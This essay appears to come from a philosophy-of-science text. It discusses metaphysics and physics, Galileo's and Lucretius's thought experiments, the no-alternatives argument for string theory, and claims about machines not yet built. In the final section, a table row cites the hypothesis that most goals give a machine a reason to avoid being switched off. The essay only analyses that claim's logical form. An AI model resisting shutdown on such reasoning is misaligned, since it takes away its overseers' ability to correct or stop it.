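A theorem applies to physical things only if its premises are true of them. Suppose a surveyor measures two sides of a field as 30 and 40 metres. By Pythagoras's theorem, she can conclude that the diagonal is 50 metres without measuring it, provided that the corner is square and the ground is flat. If she then measures it and gets 52, the theorem is still true, but the corner is not square, the ground is not flat, or one of her measurements is wrong.

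Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the same day that Alpöge released the Riemann proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes it as stronger than an earlier solution by OpenAI. They proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, even without an outside force. Water will never do this, since it consists of molecules and the equations treat a fluid as continuous at every scale. Physicists can infer from the theorem that the equations must stop describing water before the speed becomes infinite, but they need other theories and experiments to find out what the water does instead.

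## Whether metaphysics adds knowledge of the world

Metaphysicians make claims about the world itself, usually without doing experiments, whereas mathematicians can prove theorems without claiming that anything physical fits them. Metaphysicians ask what things are ultimately made of, whether the future already exists, and what makes a thing the same thing over time. If a shipowner replaces every plank of her ship, one by one, people can agree about where each plank went and still disagree about whether she has the same ship.

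Argument alone may not be able to settle metaphysical questions. In *Against Metaphysics*, Norton (2026) argues that people can learn how the world happens to be only from experience. Without it, he thinks, the only test of a view is whether it contradicts itself, and too many views pass. For example, *presentists* hold that only what exists now is real, while *eternalists* hold that past, present and future events are equally real. In 2015 Norton published a spoof in which future events are real but stop being real once they have happened, like a burning fuse. He later found that surveys of the subject already listed this view as the "shrinking block".

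Carnap would have treated such disputes as choices between languages. Norton accepts that the rival views may be meaningful but thinks nobody has a way to choose between them.

### Ladyman and Ross's rule

Ladyman and Ross made the best-known recent attack on metaphysics in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They say that analytic metaphysics, the kind most English-speaking philosophers practise, "should be discontinued". They argue that metaphysicians test their theories against intuitions, which evolved for dealing with everyday objects, not for discovering what the universe is like. They also complain that metaphysicians ignore modern physics. In a passage that McKenzie quotes in *On The Prospects of an Effective Metaphysics*, they say that if it does not matter that classical physics is false, metaphysicians might as well use Aristotle's physics.

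They want to reform metaphysics rather than abolish it. Under their *Principle of Naturalistic Closure*, a new metaphysical claim deserves attention only if it would help show how two or more scientific hypotheses, at least one of them from fundamental physics, explain more together than they do separately.

The claim that matter consists of atoms would probably have passed this test in the nineteenth century. Chemists had concluded that mercury vapour consists of single atoms, and physicists could use Newton's mechanics to work out how a collection of particles stores heat. If atoms are real, these two hypotheses together explain how much heat it takes to warm mercury vapour, which neither explains alone. Some metaphysicians claim that a statue and its clay are two different things in the same place, but this claim does not seem to help anyone connect scientific hypotheses.

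Critics object that the principle fails its own test, since it does not connect scientific hypotheses. Ladyman and Ross can answer that it is advice about which claims to work on and that people should judge it by its results. But a claim that fails the test may still be true, so the principle cannot show that the statue and the clay are one thing.

Others doubt that the reform can succeed. In *Can Metaphysics Be Naturalized?*, Melnyk is prepared to conclude that metaphysics cannot become part of science. Norton welcomes philosophical work based on physics but does not want to call it metaphysics. He compares using that name to merging astronomy with astrology, which would give astrologers credit they had not earned.

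### Can two things be exactly alike?

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that no two things share all their properties, a principle now called the *identity of indiscernibles*. He argued that everything has a reason, and that if two things were exactly alike, there could be no reason for the first to be here and the second there rather than the reverse.

Everyday objects seem to obey the principle. Two ball bearings from the same factory have different scratches, and even if they did not, they would be in different places. Electrons are harder to tell apart. They all have the same mass and charge, and the two electrons in an ordinary helium atom also occupy the same region around the nucleus. Measuring both spins along the same axis gives opposite results, but before the measurement neither electron is the "up" one. In standard quantum mechanics, whatever is true of one electron taken by itself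 is also true of the other.

According to Salimkhani and Rolffs, in *On Progress in Science and Metaphysics*, the orthodox view is that Leibniz's principle is false or holds only in a very weak sense. A defender can still save it by adding an assumption.

| Assumption | How it saves the principle | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Relations count as differences | Each electron has the opposite spin to the other, but not to itself | The principle becomes much weaker, and the relation seems to presuppose that there are two electrons |
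| The atom contains one object with the mass and charge of two electrons | There are no longer two things that are exactly alike | Pulling an electron out of the atom splits one object into two |
| Particles always have definite positions, as in Bohm's theory | The electrons are in different places | The defender has to add exact positions that standard quantum mechanics does without |

The physics therefore refutes the principle only when combined with three other claims: that the standard theory leaves nothing out, that helium contains two electrons, and that a relation like "has the opposite spin to" is not enough to distinguish them. But Leibniz thought reasoning alone showed that no two things could be exactly alike. His view is much harder to believe now that physicists have a very successful theory which, on its most common reading, describes exactly alike particles in every helium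 atom.

Someone who gives up the principle still has to say what makes the electrons two. Perhaps they are simply different, and nothing explains it. Or perhaps they are not individual things at all. The way physicists count arrangements of photons seems to support the second answer. Suppose two photons can each be in state A or state B, and every arrangement is equally likely. Two coins would have four arrangements, two of them with different faces showing. For the photons, physicists have to count only three arrangements to get the right predictions: both in A, both in B, and one in each. Swapping the photons does not produce a new arrangement, which suggests that they lack individual identities.

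However, someone could say that photons do have identities and that the laws of nature allow only states in which swapping them makes no difference. Arroyo and Morganti (2025) conclude in *Naturalistic Metaphysics and the Parity Thesis* that quantum mechanics does not settle whether its objects are individuals.

### Is only the present real?

Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, poses a problem for presentism. The theory implies that people who move relative to each other disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. Suppose a man walks past a woman on a bench, towards the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. The event he calculates to be happening in Andromeda as he passes her is about four days later than the one she calculates.

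Hilary Putnam used this to argue against presentism. The man is real for the woman when he passes her, and the event in Andromeda is real for him because, by his reckoning, it is happening at that moment. If whatever is real for a real person is real, the event is also real for her, though by her reckoning it will not happen for another four days. By choosing other observers, we can reach the same conclusion about any event, however distant in time. A presentist could avoid this conclusion by holding that nothing is real for anyone except what is happening exactly where they are, but hardly anybody believes that.

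Presentists can instead say that one person's reckoning is correct, although no experiment could reveal whose. This is consistent with every measurement, but it requires a fact that nobody can ever detect, much like the force that Poincaré said could save Euclid's geometry.

Norton mentions a more promising option. Special relativity ignores gravity, and the models cosmologists use for the expanding universe single out one relation of simultaneity. Roughly, two events are simultaneous if clocks moving with the surrounding matter show the same time since the expansion began. But these models assume that matter is evenly spread, which is true only on average. Einstein's equations also have solutions without any such universal time, including one Kurt Gödel found in 1949. Whether there is a present would then depend on how matter happens to be arranged, which is an odd result for a theory about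 what it is to be real. Salimkhani and Rolffs report that most philosophers do not think such models help presentism much.

*A Distinction Between Science and Philosophy* (2011) suggests counting a disagreement as philosophical if both sides' complete theories predict the same observations, and as scientific if they do not. By this standard, whether clocks and light signals reveal a universal present is a scientific question, and physicists have good evidence that they do not. Whether an undetectable universal present exists is a philosophical question. Relativity passed its tests because nobody could detect a universal present, and would have passed them just as well if there were a hidden one.

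The physics still weakens the case for presentism. People believe in a universal present mainly because they seem to share a present with everyone around them. But light crosses a room in about twenty billionths of a second, and people move very slowly compared with light, so they would seem to share a present whether or not a universal one existed.

### Does science need a chart of what is possible?

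E. J. Lowe defended metaphysics by distinguishing its task from that of science. In a passage Norton quotes, he says that metaphysicians work out what could exist, and that only empirical evidence can show which of these possibilities is actual. Lowe's student Tahko (2008), in *The Necessity of Metaphysics*, argues that scientists already rely on this kind of reasoning, which he thinks is a priori, because they have to consider what is possible in order to propose a hypothesis. Rowbottom (2004), in *Destructive realism*, similarly describes science as a process of elimination, in which people use reason to determine what the world could be like and observation to rule possibilities out.

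Nobody can test a possibility before someone has thought of it. Einstein, for instance, could not have proposed that space is curved without Riemann's geometry. But that geometry was mathematics, and it is less clear that he needed anything from metaphysicians.

Philosophers have also been bad at deciding what is impossible. Leibniz ruled out two things being exactly alike, and Kant ruled out any experience of a non-Euclidean space. Norton adds that Newton thought gravity could not act across empty space, and that nineteenth-century physicists found very strong evidence that it does. Einstein's theory later changed physicists' view again. Lowe's examples of metaphysical doctrines include the claim that a cause cannot come after its effect. Norton objects that anyone who accepted this on a priori grounds would see no point in looking for evidence of such causes. People may be unable to imagine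 how something could happen because nobody has thought of the right theory yet.

Tahko can accept much of this. He thinks a priori and empirical knowledge constantly build on each other, and that metaphysical theories must be consistent with established science. This is sensible, but it means scientists can correct their chart of what is possible as they go along. Their need for a chart is therefore no evidence that the one they start with is right.

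### Metaphysics as model-building

L. A. Paul (2012) defends metaphysics on the grounds that it shares a method with science. As Arroyo and Morganti describe her view, scientists and metaphysicians both build theories and compare them for simplicity, elegance and explanatory strength, but metaphysicians ask more basic questions, such as whether an object is anything more than a bundle of properties. Nina Emery (2023) argues that most metaphysicians are already committed to using scientists' methods, since they refuse to contradict well-established science out of trust in those methods. If scientists choose the simplest theory that fits the data, metaphysicians may do so too.

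Norton replies that simplicity is a good guide only when people already know something about the subject. A curve for the height of the tide is best built from regular waves, because the Moon and Sun drive the tides in regular cycles, while a parabola is a better choice for the path of a thrown ball. People could not make these choices using only a general rule about which curves are simple.

Even when scientists have such knowledge, their best explanation may be wrong. Le Verrier's case for the planet Vulcan was as simple as his case for Neptune and fitted the data equally well, but astronomers found only Neptune. If they had not been able to look, they would have had about as much reason to believe in Vulcan as in Neptune, and metaphysicians usually cannot check their explanations by observation.

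They also disagree about what simplicity favours. David Lewis argued that every possible world is real, including worlds with talking donkeys. He thought this was worth believing because it lets philosophers explain possibility and much else with very few basic concepts. Robert Stalnaker replied that economy counts against positing so many extra universes.

Sider, in *Writing the Book of the World*, thinks that a theory's basic concepts matter as much as the things it says exist. For example, people who use Goodman's word "grue" for emeralds before 2100 are saying something true, but the word seems to group things in a way that matches no real division in nature. Sider holds that the basic terms of a fundamental theory represent the world's structure, so every extra basic term is a further claim about it. A presentist who adds an undetectable "now" to physics therefore has to justify the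 extra structure, even if she adds no new objects.

This is a good reason not to treat a theory's vocabulary as an arbitrary choice. It is less clear that people can find out which terms match the world's structure. For example, we can define "all" using "there is" and "not", or define "there is" using "all" and "not". Physicists can use either term, and it is hard to see what could show that one is more basic.

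### When physicists replace their theories

Kerry McKenzie, a philosopher of physics, raises a problem for metaphysicians who do follow science. Physicists expect to replace their current theories, but their work keeps its worth because an old theory can remain approximately true. For example, Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by only about one part in a hundred quadrillion on how fast the clock of someone walking past runs. But this does not make presentism approximately true, because Putnam's argument against it works for any finite speed of light.

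McKenzie thinks this is typical, because metaphysical categories are all or nothing. Metaphysicians call a property *intrinsic* if a thing has it regardless of what else exists, and *extrinsic* if it depends on something else. A property that depends even slightly on other things is extrinsic. Similarly, a world in which Newton's predictions are almost certain to come true is still not deterministic.

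McKenzie argues that metaphysicians cannot simply say that different metaphysical theories are true at different levels, so that planets might follow definite paths even if electrons do not. Physicists have to justify this kind of claim. They can start from quantum mechanics and show that light and air disturb a speck of dust so often that it behaves almost exactly as Newton's laws predict. Metaphysicians cannot use this result, because an approximate match is not enough to support a claim about determinism or identity.

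She concludes that people should be deeply sceptical about the value of metaphysics until physicists have a final theory. This scepticism applies to Ladyman and Ross, who hold that the world fundamentally consists of structure, as well as to their opponents. Ladyman and Ross expect future philosophers to reject most or all of their account.

Several philosophers have tried to show that metaphysicians can make progress anyway. In *Towards a New Account of Progress in Metaphysics*, Goldman (2025) suggests that a theory with many claims can get closer to the truth by having more true ones, and that metaphysicians also make progress by building tools for others to use. Silva (2025) measures how similar two metaphysical views are by dividing the number of properties they share by the number that at least one of them has. If each has three properties and they share two, their similarity is 2/4,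 or 0.5. But this depends on how we count properties, since splitting a shared property into two would raise the similarity to 3/5.

Salimkhani and Rolffs question McKenzie's idea of progress. Particle physicists often work on many rival theories at once and use experiments to rule some out. When they found that the Higgs boson has a mass of about 125 GeV (a unit particle physicists use for mass), they could reject every theory that predicted 115 or less, even though those theories did not form a series of better and better approximations. In the same way, metaphysicians make progress when they develop new theories or discover that an old one conflicts with physics.

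This describes a real kind of progress, but it does not fully answer McKenzie. If physicists replace the theory that ruled out a metaphysical view, the view may return. In 2009, for example, Petr Hořava proposed a theory of gravity with a preferred division of events into moments. Evidence for his theory would make presentism much more attractive. Salimkhani and Rolffs accept that such reversals can happen.

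They also need to explain why developing theories about invisible kobolds would not be progress. They answer that such theories are needlessly complicated and that no serious scientific theory suggests them. The second reason is safer, because the first depends on the disputed claim that simplicity is evidence in metaphysics.

McKenzie's argument matters less to people who do not expect metaphysical theories to be true. Bryant (2024), in *Naturalized Metaphysics without Scientific Realism*, argues that philosophers can base metaphysics on science without believing that scientific theories are true. Arroyo and Morganti believe that the best scientific theories are on the track of the truth, but deny that this commits them to the metaphysics philosophers add to those theories. They would keep metaphysics because it can still be useful. For instance, working out what we must accept to keep Leibniz's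 principle helps people understand quantum mechanics, even if the principle is false. Philosophers can also know that *if* the standard theory is complete and helium contains two electrons, then either the principle is false or relations count as differences. That conditional statement would still be true under a new theory of physics, though it might be less interesting.

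## Thought experiments and untested theories in physics

Metaphysicians can rarely check their conclusions by observation. Physicists usually can, but they sometimes rely on reasoning instead, either because a thought experiment seems to be enough or because nobody can carry out the real one. The best-known thought experiment is about falling stones.

### Galileo's two stones

Aristotle held that heavier bodies fall faster in proportion to their weight, so that a stone ten times as heavy falls ten times as fast. Galileo attacked this in his dialogue *Two New Sciences* (1638), in a passage reproduced by Fowler, in *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration*. One speaker reports that he has dropped a cannonball and a musket ball from 200 cubits (roughly 100 metres), and that the cannonball was less than a hand's span ahead at the ground. Another speaker, Salviati, says that people can refute Aristotle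 without any further experiment:

1. Suppose that a large stone falls at a speed of 8 and a small one at a speed of 4.
2. If we tie them together, the small stone holds the large one back and the large one pulls the small one along, so the pair falls at a speed between 4 and 8.
3. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone. If heavier bodies fall faster, it falls faster than 8. (By Aristotle's exact rule, it falls at 12.)
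4. The pair cannot fall both slower and faster than 8, so it is false that heavier bodies fall faster.

The second step is not a truth of logic. El Skaf (2018) reports in *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment* that Galileo had already used the argument in a manuscript of about 1590, where he supported this step with everyday examples, such as a piece of wood tied to an inflated bladder. The step can fail. When two raindrops merge, the new drop falls faster than either did, because it has less surface for its weight and the air slows it less. El Skaf describes a similar case in which someone melts two lead balls into one.

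A follower of Aristotle could therefore say that stones behave like raindrops. Galileo knew that air slows small bodies more than large ones, and he explained this later in the book. But his argument works only if we ignore this effect, and he could not assume a vacuum, since Aristotle's followers thought a vacuum was impossible. Schrenk (2004), in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on free falling Bodies*, doubts that the argument refutes Aristotle at all. It seems to refute him if we accept the second step, which is plausible for compact stones in thin air.

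### The hidden premise

People often say the argument also proves that *all* bodies fall at the same speed in a vacuum. The philosopher John Norton pointed out in 1996 that this conclusion requires a further premise, that a body's speed depends only on its weight.

The proof is easy if we assume that only weight can affect how fast a body falls. Identical stones fall at the same speed, and if we tie a hundred of them together, none holds the others back, so the bundle also falls at that speed. A body a hundred times as heavy as one stone therefore falls no faster, and under this assumption the same is true whether the body is made of stone, lead or cork.

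Without the premise, the argument shows only that weight makes no difference between bodies of the same material. Suppose speed in a vacuum were proportional to density. Two balls of the same size, with densities of 8 and 4, would fall at speeds of 8 and 4. Tied together, they would have an average density of 6 and fall at a speed of 6. This is between the two original speeds, as the second step requires, so there is no contradiction.

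In 1590, Galileo already had the argument about the stones, but he still thought that gold would fall faster than silver in a vacuum. In *Two New Sciences*, Salviati claims only that bodies of the same density fall at the same speed, and Galileo uses observations to extend this to other bodies. Gold sinks in mercury while lead floats, but balls of gold and copper dropped 100 cubits through air land within four finger-widths of each other. The differences shrink as the medium gets thinner, so he thought it "highly probable" that they would disappear in a vacuum.

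He also noticed that when a lead ball and a bladder fall together, the ratio between the distances they have covered keeps growing. Their densities stay the same throughout the fall, so he attributed the change to air resistance, which increases with speed.

Physicists still run experiments to test the law that all objects fall at the same rate in a vacuum. In 2022 the team behind the French satellite MICROSCOPE reported that titanium and platinum fall at the same rate to within a few parts in a million billion.

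### Can people perceive a law of nature?

In *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, Brown argues that Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies gives a priori knowledge of nature. He points out that people need no new observations to move from Aristotle's theory to Galileo's. He also denies that the result is a truth of logic, because bodies could have fallen at speeds that depend on their colour. Tying two red balls together does not make anything redder, so Galileo's contradiction would not arise.

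The example of colour also counts against Brown. If the argument cannot rule out an effect of colour or density, it cannot establish that all bodies fall alike. Brown says the argument rules out an effect of any property that adds up when we join two bodies, such as weight or volume. But the law also requires that properties which do *not* add up make no difference to how bodies fall.

Brown explains such knowledge by analogy with mathematics. He thinks mathematicians can perceive abstract objects, such as numbers, with the mind's eye. He also thinks laws of nature are abstract, because they are links between properties and not just patterns of events. So perhaps people can perceive laws in the same way, though they may make mistakes.

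Like other defenders of rational insight, Brown has to explain why these perceptions should match the facts. His task is harder than theirs because he thinks the laws of nature could have been different. Understanding what "and" means may be enough to know how to reason with it, but no one can tell which of several possible laws of falling is the actual one just from the meaning of "fall". Brown's view also makes it odd that Galileo had the thought experiment for so long while believing a different law.

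In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, Norton argues that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument told as a story. Its premises come from experience, and its conclusion follows from them by deduction or induction. Norton says he has been able to rewrite every thought experiment he has examined as such an argument. He thinks that if people had some other route to knowledge, it would be a strange coincidence that it never took them further than argument could.

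Brown replies that this does not show how people actually reach their conclusions. We could find out which of two people is bigger by counting their molecules and would get the same answer as by looking, but in fact we look. He also offers a picture that proves that 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*²/2 + *n*/2. We draw a staircase of small squares, with one in the first row, two in the second, and so on. The staircase consists of half an *n*-by-*n* square plus *n* half-squares along the diagonal. The usual proof is by mathematical induction, which shows that if the formula holds for one number, it holds for the next. When Brown asked audiences of mathematicians whether they saw induction in the picture, about half said yes and half said no.

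Brown may be right that people reach the conclusion without going through an argument, but they still need an argument to defend it. Someone who doubts Galileo's second step needs a reason to believe that tied bodies fall at an intermediate speed, and telling her to look harder with her mind's eye does not give her one. The reasons Galileo gave in 1590 came from experience.

Norton combines empiricism with the claim that thought experiments are arguments. A rationalist could accept that claim while holding that people know some of the premises a priori. Norton does not try to refute this position. He treats empiricism as the default because most philosophers of science accept it. *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) objects that, by his own empiricist standards, no thought experiment is justified in a deep sense. Empiricists still have to explain what justifies the rules of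 inference, which Quine's followers have found difficult.

### A spear at the edge of space

Brown and Norton both discuss a thought experiment that misled people for two thousand years. The Roman poet Lucretius imagined someone at the edge of the universe throwing a spear outwards. If the spear flies on, there is space beyond the edge. If it bounces back, something beyond the edge must have stopped it, and that thing is in space too. Either way, the supposed edge is not the edge of space, so Lucretius concluded that space is infinite. (Archytas, a Greek philosopher, had earlier told the story with a stick.)

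The argument does not show that space is infinite, though it may be. An ant can crawl over a globe forever without reaching an edge, even though the globe's surface is finite. Riemann pointed out in his 1854 lecture that three-dimensional space could also be finite and have no edge.

Norton can trace the error in Lucretius's argument to a false hidden premise, that a finite space must have an edge. Brown has to say that Lucretius misperceived something. He accepts that this can happen, and compares it to mistakes of eyesight. Norton answers that we know a great deal about when eyesight fails, for example in weak light or at a distance, but nothing similar about when people misperceive a law.

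Norton pairs the story with an argument of Aristotle's for the opposite conclusion. An endless line turns around a fixed centre, starting parallel to a second endless line that stays still. As soon as the first line has turned at all, it crosses the second somewhere, perhaps very far away. But there is no first angle at which they cross, because if they cross at 10 degrees, they had already crossed at 5. Aristotle wrongly assumed that there must be a first angle, so he inferred that the lines never cross. Because that is absurd, he concluded that the universe cannot be infinite.

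Norton's account explains both failures better than Brown's, though only in hindsight. Someone who wrote out Lucretius's argument line by line in 1500 would probably have accepted every premise, because nobody had yet described a finite space without an edge.

### Reasons to trust string theory

Anyone can roughly check Galileo's conclusion by dropping objects from a tower, but physicists do not have the means to check string theory. The theory describes particles as tiny vibrating strings and is meant to combine quantum mechanics with gravity. If the strings are as small as most theorists expect, a collider would need about a million billion times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider to reveal them. The obstacle is practical, as it was for astronomers in 1900 who could not see the far side of the Moon. Even so, many physicists are fairly confident that the theory is on the right track.

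In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), the philosopher Richard Dawid identified three reasons for this confidence:

- *No alternatives*: physicists have looked hard for another theory that does the same job and have not found one.
- *Unexpected explanations*: the theory also explains things that nobody designed it to explain.
- *The record of similar theories*: earlier theories that physicists trusted for such reasons later passed experimental tests.

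The usual example of an unexpected explanation is the entropy of black holes, which measures how many microscopic arrangements a black hole could have. Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found a formula for it in the 1970s. In 1996, Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa derived the same result for certain idealised black holes by counting arrangements of strings and related objects. This is impressive, but physicists working on a rival theory, loop quantum gravity, have also derived the formula, though they originally had to adjust a free parameter to get it right.

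The Higgs boson is the best example for the third reason. From the 1980s onwards, physicists strongly expected to find some version of it because they knew of no other way to account for their data, and in 2012 experimenters at the LHC found it. General relativity is a weaker example because, as *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) points out, Einstein was checking his ideas against Mercury's orbit while he developed the theory, and other theories of gravity were available at the time.

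Expectations based on theory have also failed. Many physicists expected the LHC to find a family of additional particles predicted by a principle called supersymmetry, but it found none in its first ten years.

### How a failed search can support a theory

The claim about alternatives is the easiest of the three to make precise. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that, under certain assumptions, failing to find an alternative makes a theory more likely to be right. They use four variables:

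- *T*: the theory fits all observations, past and future.
- *F*: scientists have searched hard and have not found an alternative.
- *Y*: the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. An alternative has to fit the existing data, meet the same theoretical requirements and make different predictions about future experiments.
- *D*: how difficult the problem is for the scientists working on it.

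String theory does not predict whether physicists will think of another theory, so *F* cannot support *T* in the way that an ordinary successful prediction would. The support has to go through *Y*. If scientists find no alternatives, there are probably few, and if there are few, the theory they have is more likely to be the right one. The proof relies on five assumptions:

1. For someone who already knows how many alternatives exist, learning that nobody has found one makes no difference to how likely *T* is.
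2. The number of alternatives is independent of how difficult the problem is.
3. A search is never more likely to fail because there are more alternatives, or less likely to fail because the problem is harder.
4. *T* is never more likely because there are more alternatives.
5. There are at least two possible values of *Y* for which the chance of a failed search and the chance of *T* are both strictly higher at the smaller value.

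Let *y*ₖ be the prior probability that exactly *k* alternatives exist. Let *t*ₖ be the probability of *T* in that case, and *f*ₖ the probability of *F*, averaged over the possible levels of difficulty. (The second assumption allows us to use the same average for every *k*.) If we add up over all values of *k*, we get:

P(*T*) = Σ *y*ₖ*t*ₖ

P(*F*) = Σ *y*ₖ*f*ₖ

P(*T* and *F*) = Σ *y*ₖ*t*ₖ*f*ₖ

The last line uses the first assumption. *F* makes *T* more likely if P(*T* and *F*) is greater than P(*T*) × P(*F*), and some algebra shows that the difference between them is

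½ Σ *y*ᵢ*y*ₖ(*t*ᵢ − *t*ₖ)(*f*ᵢ − *f*ₖ),

where the sum covers every pair of values *i* and *k*. If *i* is smaller than *k*, neither bracket can be negative, by the third and fourth assumptions. If *i* is larger, neither can be positive. So the product of the two brackets is never negative, and by the fifth assumption it is positive for at least one pair. The difference is therefore positive, which completes the proof.

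The result also holds for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as she is not certain of it. In *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, Frederik Herzberg later proved a more general version that does not need the second assumption. Some other condition has to replace it, because if problems with many solutions were also much harder, failing to find a second solution might be a sign that there are many.

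### How much support?

The theorem shows that a failed search for alternatives gives a theory *some* support, but possibly very little. Suppose exactly one of the possible theories is right, and our theory has either no alternatives or nine. It is certainly right if it has none and has a 10% chance of being right if it has nine. If a long search has a 20% chance of finding any given alternative, it will miss all nine about 13% of the time.

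Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that no alternatives exist should initially give our theory a probability of 19% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). The probability that the search fails is about 22% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.134), and the probability that it fails and our theory is right is about 11% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.134). If the search fails, she should raise her probability for the theory to about 51%.

The table's last column adds a 50% chance that the problem is so hard that the search would find any given alternative only 1% of the time.

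| Prior probability of no alternatives | Probability that the theory is right, before the search | After a failed search | After a failed search, if the problem may be very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 89% | 69% |
| 10% | 19% | 51% | 26% |
| 1% | 11% | 16% | 12% |

In the middle row, the failed search also raises the probability that the problem is very hard from 50% to 81%. She mainly learns that physicists are not good at solving this kind of problem. Dawid and colleagues recognise this difficulty and acknowledge that scientists with different priors will disagree about how much the search shows.

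They suggest basing the priors on the record of similar theories. If scientists in a field keep finding theories that go on to make correct predictions, those theories probably had few alternatives, since otherwise the scientists would often have picked a wrong one. The field's newest theory may also have few alternatives. The argument from no alternatives then depends heavily on the third of Dawid's reasons and on how similar string theory is to the theories that succeeded.

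Tushar Menon argued in 2018 that the no alternatives argument carries weight only with contrived priors. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the priors the argument needs are plausible in a successful research field. That seems right about particle physics in the 1970s, when experimenters were regularly testing new theories. It is less clear that the same priors are reasonable for a theory about energies far beyond any yet reached.

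Dawid and colleagues also ask whether the argument could support philosophical theories, since philosophers often defend a view by arguing that no other consistent answer is available. They think it could in principle, but philosophical theories have no record of passing experimental tests, so there is no basis for estimating how many alternatives philosophers have missed.

### The case against

In their 2014 *Nature* article *Defend the integrity of physics*, the physicists George Ellis and Joe Silk objected to colleagues who thought that a sufficiently elegant and explanatory theory did not need experimental tests. They called this a break with centuries of tradition and wanted only testable theories to be called science. Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science* notes that this standard would exclude most of the leading theories of the previous forty years.

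Carlo Rovelli, one of the founders of loop quantum gravity, criticises Dawid more directly in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016). He says string theory does have alternatives, and that any theory lacks them if we make suitable assumptions, which may be wrong. Euclid's account of space, for example, had no alternative as long as people took all his axioms for granted.

Rovelli also warns that people who have devoted their lives to a theory will pile up arguments in its favour. This matters for the theorem because a failed search for alternatives is evidence only if people really searched. If most jobs go to string theorists, few people will look for anything else. Daniele Oriti, in *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), recommends that physicists develop many competing theories. A failure to find alternatives, which Dawid's argument relies on, would then be stronger evidence.

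Philippe van Basshuysen objects that the proof begs the question against empiricists. A strict empiricist could say that only observations of the things a theory describes can count for or against it, and so reject the assumptions that connect *T* with the number of alternatives. But this position is hard to accept, because a detective who has ruled out every suspect but one has some reason to believe the last one is guilty, and more reason if the list of suspects was probably complete.

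### Assessment without replacing tests

Dawid replies that he is describing how physicists assess a theory *before* they can test it, and is not proposing to do without tests. Rovelli accepts that scientists need such preliminary appraisals, and credits Dawid with analysing them. But he objects to calling the result "confirmation", because in ordinary language a confirmed theory is one that people can rely on. Bayesians use the word for any increase in probability, so they would count even the rise from 11% to 12% in the table as confirmation. Much of the disagreement is about this word. Ellis and Silk's complaint is fair against anyone who would treat string theory as established, but the theorem does not justify treating it that way.

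The word "non-empirical" is also misleading. Dawid and colleagues use it for evidence that is not about the things the theory describes. But people learn by observation that physicists have searched for alternatives and found none, or that the Higgs boson was found where they expected it. So a belief in string theory based on such evidence is empirical by the usual definition, not a priori. Some philosophers now call this "meta-empirical" assessment, which is a better name.

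*Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) describes opinions about string theory as highly divergent, with Dawid and most string theorists still convinced that the theory has no serious alternative.

Astronomers may be able to provide more direct evidence. In 2018 Vafa and colleagues conjectured that string theory does not allow dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, to stay constant forever. In March 2025 the DESI project, which maps millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy is getting weaker. But other string theorists dispute the conjecture, and physicists can also describe a weakening dark energy without string theory. Even if further observations confirm the weakening, it will favour string theory only over theories in which dark energy is constant.

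## What reasoning alone can show about systems not yet built

String theory is about particles that already exist, even if no collider can reveal their structure. People also argue about machines that do not exist yet, such as a computer that can do everything a person can. They cannot examine these machines, so they reason from what they know about computation, goals and history. The logical form of each claim determines what could count against it.

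| Form of the claim | Example | What would refute it | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine of this kind will ever do this | No program that learns only from text will ever add 3 and 5 | One program that does | A proof, but no number of failed programs |
| Such a machine is possible | Some computer program could think as well as a person | A proof, but no number of failed programs | Building one |
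| If a system meets these conditions, this follows | If the examples can follow any pattern at all, no fast method can always learn it | A system that meets the conditions without the result | A proof |
| Most goals lead to this | Most goals give a machine a reason to avoid being switched off | A better way of counting goals, with a different result | A count, and a reason to count that way |
| This will happen by this date | A computer will be world chess champion by 1968 | The date passes and it has not happened | It happens in time |

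A machine that performs some task can be possible even if nobody ever builds it. The claim that such a machine is possible therefore does not contradict the claim that no machine will ever perform the task.

### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They defined meaning as the connection between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to achieve.

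Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is good at spotting patterns, and it learns to predict how one of the islanders will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and replies in his place. This works well for small talk. When the other islander says she has invented a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can congratulate her, because it has seen similar replies before. But then a bear chases her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus could not help, since it does not know what bears or sticks are.

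They gave a similar plea for help to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and printed its replies, none of which would have been much use to someone facing a bear. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". They concluded that this sum was too hard for GPT-2 and argued that it would be too hard for any model that learns only from text.

One such model was enough to refute that prediction. OpenAI's GPT-3, which also learned only by predicting text, appeared the same year and got every two-digit addition right in the company's tests. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears too. Most have also learned from pictures and from people's ratings of their answers, so they are a less direct test of what text alone can teach.

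Bender and Koller's defenders can reply that the argument was about meaning, not performance, and that a system might give good advice about bears without knowing what a bear is. This is consistent, but if no answer could show that a system understands, then GPT-2's bad answers were not evidence that it didn't. And if meaning by definition requires contact with things outside language, it is an analytic truth that a system without such contact lacks meaning, but we cannot infer from this what the system will be able to do.

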